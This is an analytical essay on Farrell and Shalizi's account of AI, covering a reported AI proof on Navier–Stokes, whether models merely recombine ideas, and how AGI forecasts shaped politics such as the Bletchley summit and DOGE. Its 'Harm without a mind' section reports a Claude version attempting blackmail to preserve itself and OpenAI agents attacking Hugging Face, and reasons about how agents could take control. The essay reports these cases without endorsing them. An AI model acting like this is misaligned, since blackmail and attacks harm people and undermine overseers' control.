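The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and the company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

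OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes and used the company's coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

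Much of this fits the storybook account. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both OpenAI's agents and a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Madrid pair had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows so that the total blew up. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The main strategy was therefore already in the literature, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet. Shalizi and Farrell quote the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) calls the agents "wrappers" around the accumulated knowledge of mathematics.

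The last step was not in the library. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already completed it for the simpler equations without viscosity, also with AI's help, and Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products improved its models. Even if that data did improve them, the agents went beyond what the pair had established.

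Shalizi and Farrell's account of feedback fits the OpenAI case less well. They describe mathematical agents as trying out their ideas in Lean, but OpenAI's agents reached their proof before the formal check. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put it into Lean. The agents could run code as they worked, so they may have tested parts of the proof earlier. Still, they probably did much of the work of separating sound arguments from unsound ones in the 2.7 million messages they exchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Science* that such models have no conception of truth and falsity.

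The *Science* article's other expectations have a mixed record. Farrell and his colleagues wrote that large models tend to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new, but OpenAI's agents solved a previously unsolved problem. They also suggested building "society-like" groups of models that debate and borrow from each other. OpenAI did something very like this, although its agents all ran on versions of one model. The result doesn't test Gopnik's prediction, because proving a theorem doesn't require physical experiments such as dropping a cup.

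The word "recombination" is the weakest part of the account. Every proof, including Buckmaster's, combines earlier ideas, and he credits the Madrid pair for the ones that made this attack possible. Shalizi and Farrell do not say what would show that a model was doing more than recombining.

A possible test comes from the number theorist Frank Calegari. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), he calls AI "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking mathematics in many areas. But he says the more than 700 papers OpenAI released in October made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Perhaps those problems need ideas that nobody has had yet, in which case recombining existing ideas would not be enough to solve them. Or perhaps they are just harder, and AI will solve them next year. Even then, Shalizi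 and Farrell could still say that AI had only recombined existing ideas, so their account doesn't predict whether it will solve the problems.

### Training on checked results

There is a more technical reason to doubt that "summary" is the right word. Suppose people solve a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, and all their attempts are online. A model that summarised those attempts faithfully would also succeed about once in a hundred tries. Now suppose engineers have the model make a thousand attempts, check the answers with a program, and adjust the model so that the steps in the ten correct attempts become more likely. After many rounds, it might succeed sixty times in a hundred. It would then be much better at the problem than those people were, which would make it a bad summary of what they wrote.

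AI companies do train models on checked results, though OpenAI's announcement does not describe how it trained the model behind the proof. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Shalizi says that engineers can deliberately "tilt" a model away from the distribution of its training text, and that the possibilities are "huge". That point belongs in the main argument, which otherwise describes only how such a model starts out, before further training changes it.

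A defender could reply that the checker only selects from what the model already produces. If the model never gets a problem right, there is nothing to reward. But each round changes what the model tries next, so its later answers can be very different from its early ones. The clearest case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that is not a language model. In 2017 it reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to summarise.

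Answers in chess and mathematics are quick to check because the rules are exact, but testing a drug takes years and needs patients. Gopnik's point about contact with the world therefore still largely applies in medicine and most of the sciences. But the need for that contact now looks more like a limit on how fast these systems can learn than proof that they can only pass on what people already know.

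### Harm without a mind

In the storybook essay, Shalizi and Farrell also make an admission that brings them closer to the people they criticise. Drawing on work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in *Nature*, they describe an LLM as playing a role, working out what to do by continuing a story about, say, a helpful assistant. Its training text is full of other characters, and it can slip from one role into another. Anthropic traced blackmail attempts by a version of its model Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Shalizi and Farrell cite the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face as another example of agents going wrong in this way.

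Learning that a blackmailer was only playing a part does not help the victim. A commenter on Farrell's Scientology essay made a similar point in 2023, when Farrell was arguing that LLMs would not rebel because they cannot make choices. Three years later, he and Shalizi explained how a model that makes no choices could still act out a rebellion because it was trained on so many stories about one.

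The case for existential risk therefore requires only a machine that stays in a dangerous role for long enough, with access to enough of the world, whether or not it has a mind. But an agent that slips easily into a villain's role may also slip out of it, and taking control from humanity would presumably require many agents to pursue one purpose for months or years. OpenAI's 10,000 agents pursued theirs for 88 hours, with staff steering them.

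## How AGI forecasts shape politics and hide who gains and loses

In November 2023, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Elon Musk talked about an "off switch" for hostile AI. In his *Economist* essay a month later, Farrell complained that existential risk and the promise of AI had filled the main event, while other questions went to a sideshow called the "AI Fringe". Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology thinker, had organized a "Fringe of the Fringe", where a more varied group discussed communities, transparency and power. They wanted AI to work for "eight billion people, not eight billionaires".

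Others had the same complaint. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, called extinction the "loudest perspective" in the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public assesses risks, reports that the subject had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit, and that the editors of *Nature* had urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

The summit's programme shows what one government put first, but not what it would have discussed otherwise. If ministers hadn't been worried about extinction, they might have held a summit on jobs and bias, or no summit at all, which would have meant no fringe either.

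### The questions Farrell wants asked

Farrell and colleagues made the complaint more broadly in the *Science* article, writing that the AGI story "actively distracts from the real problems and opportunities" of large models. One problem they listed is that LLMs may put office workers out of work, as earlier information technologies did to clerks, typists and human "computers". Another is the old conflict between writers and the companies that distribute their writing. They need each other, but distributors profit from getting the writing cheaply. The conflict gets worse when a few companies own models that take in everything at once, because the owners can keep most of the gains.

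They also ask who can organise. Libel law, deposit insurance and the American stock market regulator limited the damage from earlier technologies, but only because people worked for a long time to get them.

People find it harder to organise when they can't explain how they are being harmed. In their Knight Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades. If the top grade allowed up to 2 percent dirt, a farmer whose wheat had 3 percent would get the second-grade price. The owner of the grain elevator could then mix that wheat with an equal amount at 1 percent and sell all of it as top grade. The farmers felt robbed, but the system looked technical and they struggled to say how it cheated them. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI to have similar trouble, since nobody knows exactly what a model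 leaves out when it summarises.

Somebody therefore has to study the harm, but Farrell, Gopnik and Evans warn in *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* that the Trump administration has slashed funding for social science while AI companies hire social scientists away from universities. They fear that research will come to serve the companies' ambitions. If they are right, much of the neglect of this harm comes from budgets and salaries, and talking less about extinction would do little to fix it.

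### Testing the distraction claim on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

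One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so they would sound alike. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

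The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The only sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

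This is fairly good evidence that people can worry about extinction and about bias or job losses at the same time. But reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage. People could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a minister planning a summit has to leave some out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

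Farrell's complaint about the Bletchley Park summit concerned the agendas of powerful people, so the experiments hardly test it. But he has given little evidence for it beyond the summit. A better test would be to count the hearings, bills and research grants on AI and labour before and after 2023.

### Fear of extinction as a reason to oppose the companies

Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, has much the same priorities as Farrell. In the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he treats AI as the latest in a long line of machines that bosses have used against workers. He has also accused AI companies of "doom marketing", or advertising a product's power by warning that it could end the world.

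Yet Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, suggests that fear of extinction may now strengthen opposition to the industry. He was writing days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Merchant thinks the warning is wrong, and that people should worry about the companies instead of a rogue machine, but he noticed that it had spread much further than similar warnings in 2023. He thinks this is because the companies are now far richer, and people know more about their executives' conduct, the harm AI is already doing and the cost of data centers. A stream of news stories about models going rogue had also prepared the public. If he is right, anger about present harms helped the fear of extinction to spread, which is nearly the opposite of the fear distracting people from those harms.

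Some people on the left had already combined the two concerns. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin, opens with Google co-founder Larry Page, who is worth about $120 billion and has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". That anecdote could alarm readers who fear extinction and anger readers who resent billionaires, and many readers belong to both groups. Senator Bernie Sanders likewise campaigns on both superintelligence and economic power.

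Such an alliance could still end up with laws that don't address Farrell's questions. A ban on superintelligence might slow the companies down, but it would not pay a novelist whose books trained a model or help a translator who has already lost her job. Merchant's argument is about what gets people to join a movement. Distraction could still be a problem when the movement decides what to ask for.

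### From a forecast to the DOGE cuts

In discussing DOGE, Farrell argues that AGI talk gave people in Washington a reason to tear down parts of the government. This is a more active part in politics than it played at Bletchley Park, where he says it took time away from other subjects.

In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell describes a conversation he had after DOGE was announced but before its main work began. The other person had no formal role in DOGE but was "very definitely DOGE adjacent". Farrell suggested that ripping out the government's capacity to make decisions would be bad for America. He paraphrases the reply as "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026."

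He links this to a prediction by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. If so, Farrell asks, why keep expensive agencies to fund human scientists? The passage he quotes contains only the forecast, and the point about agencies is his own view of where such thinking leads.

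The Knight essay sets out the reasoning more fully. The reasoning is that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme but does so badly, because orders get distorted on the way down, whereas AGI is close and would carry them out exactly. On this view, the government can replace its officials and may as well start now.

Ball (2025) wrote in *Where We Are Headed* that a chief executive's order loses some "fidelity" at each level of management, whereas millions of AI agents would obey at once. If each of six levels passed on 90 percent of an order, only about 53 percent would reach the bottom. Ball noted that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were promoting the theory of a "unitary executive", under which the president has complete control of the executive branch. He later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

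The claim about what officials are for matters more here than when AGI arrives. Someone who thinks officials are also there to warn the president that a plan is illegal or won't work would not want to replace them with something that simply obeys, even if they expected AGI next year. The 47 percent of the order that went missing may have included the president's best idea or a mistake that somebody caught.

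### What Simon and Lindblom thought officials do

Farrell and Shalizi take their own view of bureaucracy from two American political scientists, Charles Lindblom and Herbert Simon, who was also a founder of AI. Simon argued that people have too little time and knowledge to find the best solution to most problems, so they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough. Organisations let them divide up problems that nobody could handle alone. The people at the top cannot fix all the goals in advance, because the goals conflict and officials at every level have to keep revising them.

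One of Simon's examples was the Work Projects Administration, a New Deal agency meant both to help the unemployed immediately and to revive the economy. Imagine that one plan gives 5,000 people work this winter and leaves nothing behind, while another employs 1,000 and builds a power line that factories will use for decades. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who says "you can't optimize a trade-off." A computer can pick the better plan once somebody has decided how many winter jobs a power line is worth, but it can't find that number in the data, because the number depends on whom the government most wants to help.

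Lindblom added that most coordination in a large organisation happens when offices adjust to one another, and that orders from the top account for only a small part. Rivalry between offices can also provide a check that a system run only by orders from above would lack. If the Air Force proposes an extravagant new aircraft, the Navy, which has aircraft of its own, knows enough to spot the waste and has a motive to tell its friends in Congress.

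Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that human bureaucracies can fail badly. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A machine that counted the grain accurately might have saved many of them, if the leaders had been willing to believe the count. They also think LLMs could help a lot with duller problems, such as translating between the jargons of the armed services or combining records scattered across field offices.

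Some of their objections will weaken as AI improves. For instance, they say that statistical models handle rare cases badly, whereas a clerk who meets a strange case can rethink what the rule is for. That is a reason for caution with present systems, but an AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks could presumably rethink the rule too. Their argument about trade-offs doesn't depend on the machine's limits. Even if an AGI weighed winter jobs against a power line as thoughtfully as any official, citizens would still want to know who decided what it should value.

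*How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell's companion post, frames this as a question about whom government should answer to. People who think like DOGE want officials to answer mainly to the leader. Another group of reformers, on the left and the centre-right, also complains about red tape but wants to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Farrell admits that he was slow to notice this difference and that the second group's plans for AI are "murkier". He also points out that a tool for making officials obey Trump would work equally well for the Chinese Communist Party.

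### How much the forecasts had to do with DOGE

Farrell's direct evidence is one conversation with an anonymous person. The Knight essay appears to describe the same conversation, this time about national security, so it does not add a second source. Farrell and Shalizi also cite published speculation about AGI. They cite reports that DOGE used LLMs, often badly, but a government can use LLMs without expecting AGI.

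Some independent support comes from the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who asked many people involved in the Trump administration what DOGE was for. Feeney (2025) reports that Klein was surprised by how many of them connected it with AI. They told him that the government was too cumbersome to use AI and "needs to be stripped down and rebuilt". This is better evidence than a single conversation, but it concerns preparing the government to use AI in general, which an official could support without expecting AGI by any particular date. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that "maybe a fifth" of the people in DOGE saw it as preparation for AGI.

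Feeney was puzzled that DOGE fired park rangers and weather researchers. These firings don't fit very well with the theory that the government was clearing out jobs for AI to take over, because a language model can't patrol a national park, and a government with that aim would surely have started with paperwork.

Farrell and Shalizi grant that the cuts had "many overlapping causes". Moynihan, in *DOGE*, looks at the influence of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger whose view that democracy is hopelessly broken appeals to people like Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance. People can accept that view without believing any forecast about AI. Farrell also writes that he would be "startled" to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading neo-reactionary manifestos about technology.

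In 2025 Farrell wrote that claims about AGI were "plausibly among the justifying reasons" for DOGE. His 2026 headline made the stronger claim that AI madness helped to "fuel" it. The earlier wording fits the evidence better. In the Knight essay's version of the conversation, the person called the loss of expert staff a non-issue, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. That argument offers a justification for the cuts, but it doesn't show that the forecast caused them. A forecast used this way can still do harm by removing a reason to stop the cuts, even if it motivates nobody to make them.

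It is now late 2026, and the forecast looks better than it did when Farrell heard it, since AI agents have solved mathematical problems that no one else could. But DOGE was already firing people in early 2025, long before AI was supposed to replace them, so their work had to wait or go undone. Klein made a related point to Cowen about foreign aid, that even a brilliant machine for deciding where to spend the money would not put vaccines into people's arms.

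### People who expect AGI soon and want a capable government

Klein, for example, takes short timelines seriously but still rejects the inference. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, discussed a transformative technology that might be only two or three years away. Buchanan said Biden's team had been laying a foundation for the next administration, which would have to deal with the technology as a matter of national security. Buchanan was an official rather than an AI-safety campaigner, but he clearly thought AGI would give the government more to do.

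In an argument with Klein, Cowen suggested that layoffs were an early step in preparing for AGI. Klein replied that if AI produced many more promising drugs, the government would have to make testing much easier and might need more people in some places and fewer in others. He wanted to see the AI working before anyone fired staff to make way for it. Cowen answered that federal employees are so hard to get rid of that reform may have to "start with the chainsaws", with later administrations hiring back whoever turns out to be needed. They argued mostly about how government works and how to reform it, and very little about when AGI would arrive.

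Samuel Hammond, whom Farrell and Shalizi criticise, is a harder case because his view of bureaucracy did not come from the recent forecasts of AGI. He did say in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that AGI was "quite near". But in the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), he welcomed DOGE as the fulfilment of a plan he had first described in 2015, as a young libertarian, years before ChatGPT. Under that plan, software would "eat the state" by improving core public services and making room for private companies to take over other functions of government. Hammond had also argued that sabotaging public services tends to produce bigger government in the end, a view in tension with his admiration for DOGE.

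Two months later, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warned that AGI could ruin a free country in two ways. The state might use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups with AGI might become so powerful that the state lost its authority. The paper recommends institutions that keep "meaningful human oversight". Farrell and Shalizi present the paper as a milder version of the case for replacing officials, and they quote passages about a single vast AGI system that does every task. They mention its warnings about liberty but leave out its recommendation about oversight, which makes the paper sound closer to DOGE than it is.

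Bullock is affiliated with Convergence Analysis, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. People in that field have a practical reason to want a competent state. A government that intends to inspect AI companies, or to stop one from training a dangerous model, needs officials who understand the technology and are free to report bad news, and it needs them sooner if AGI is close.
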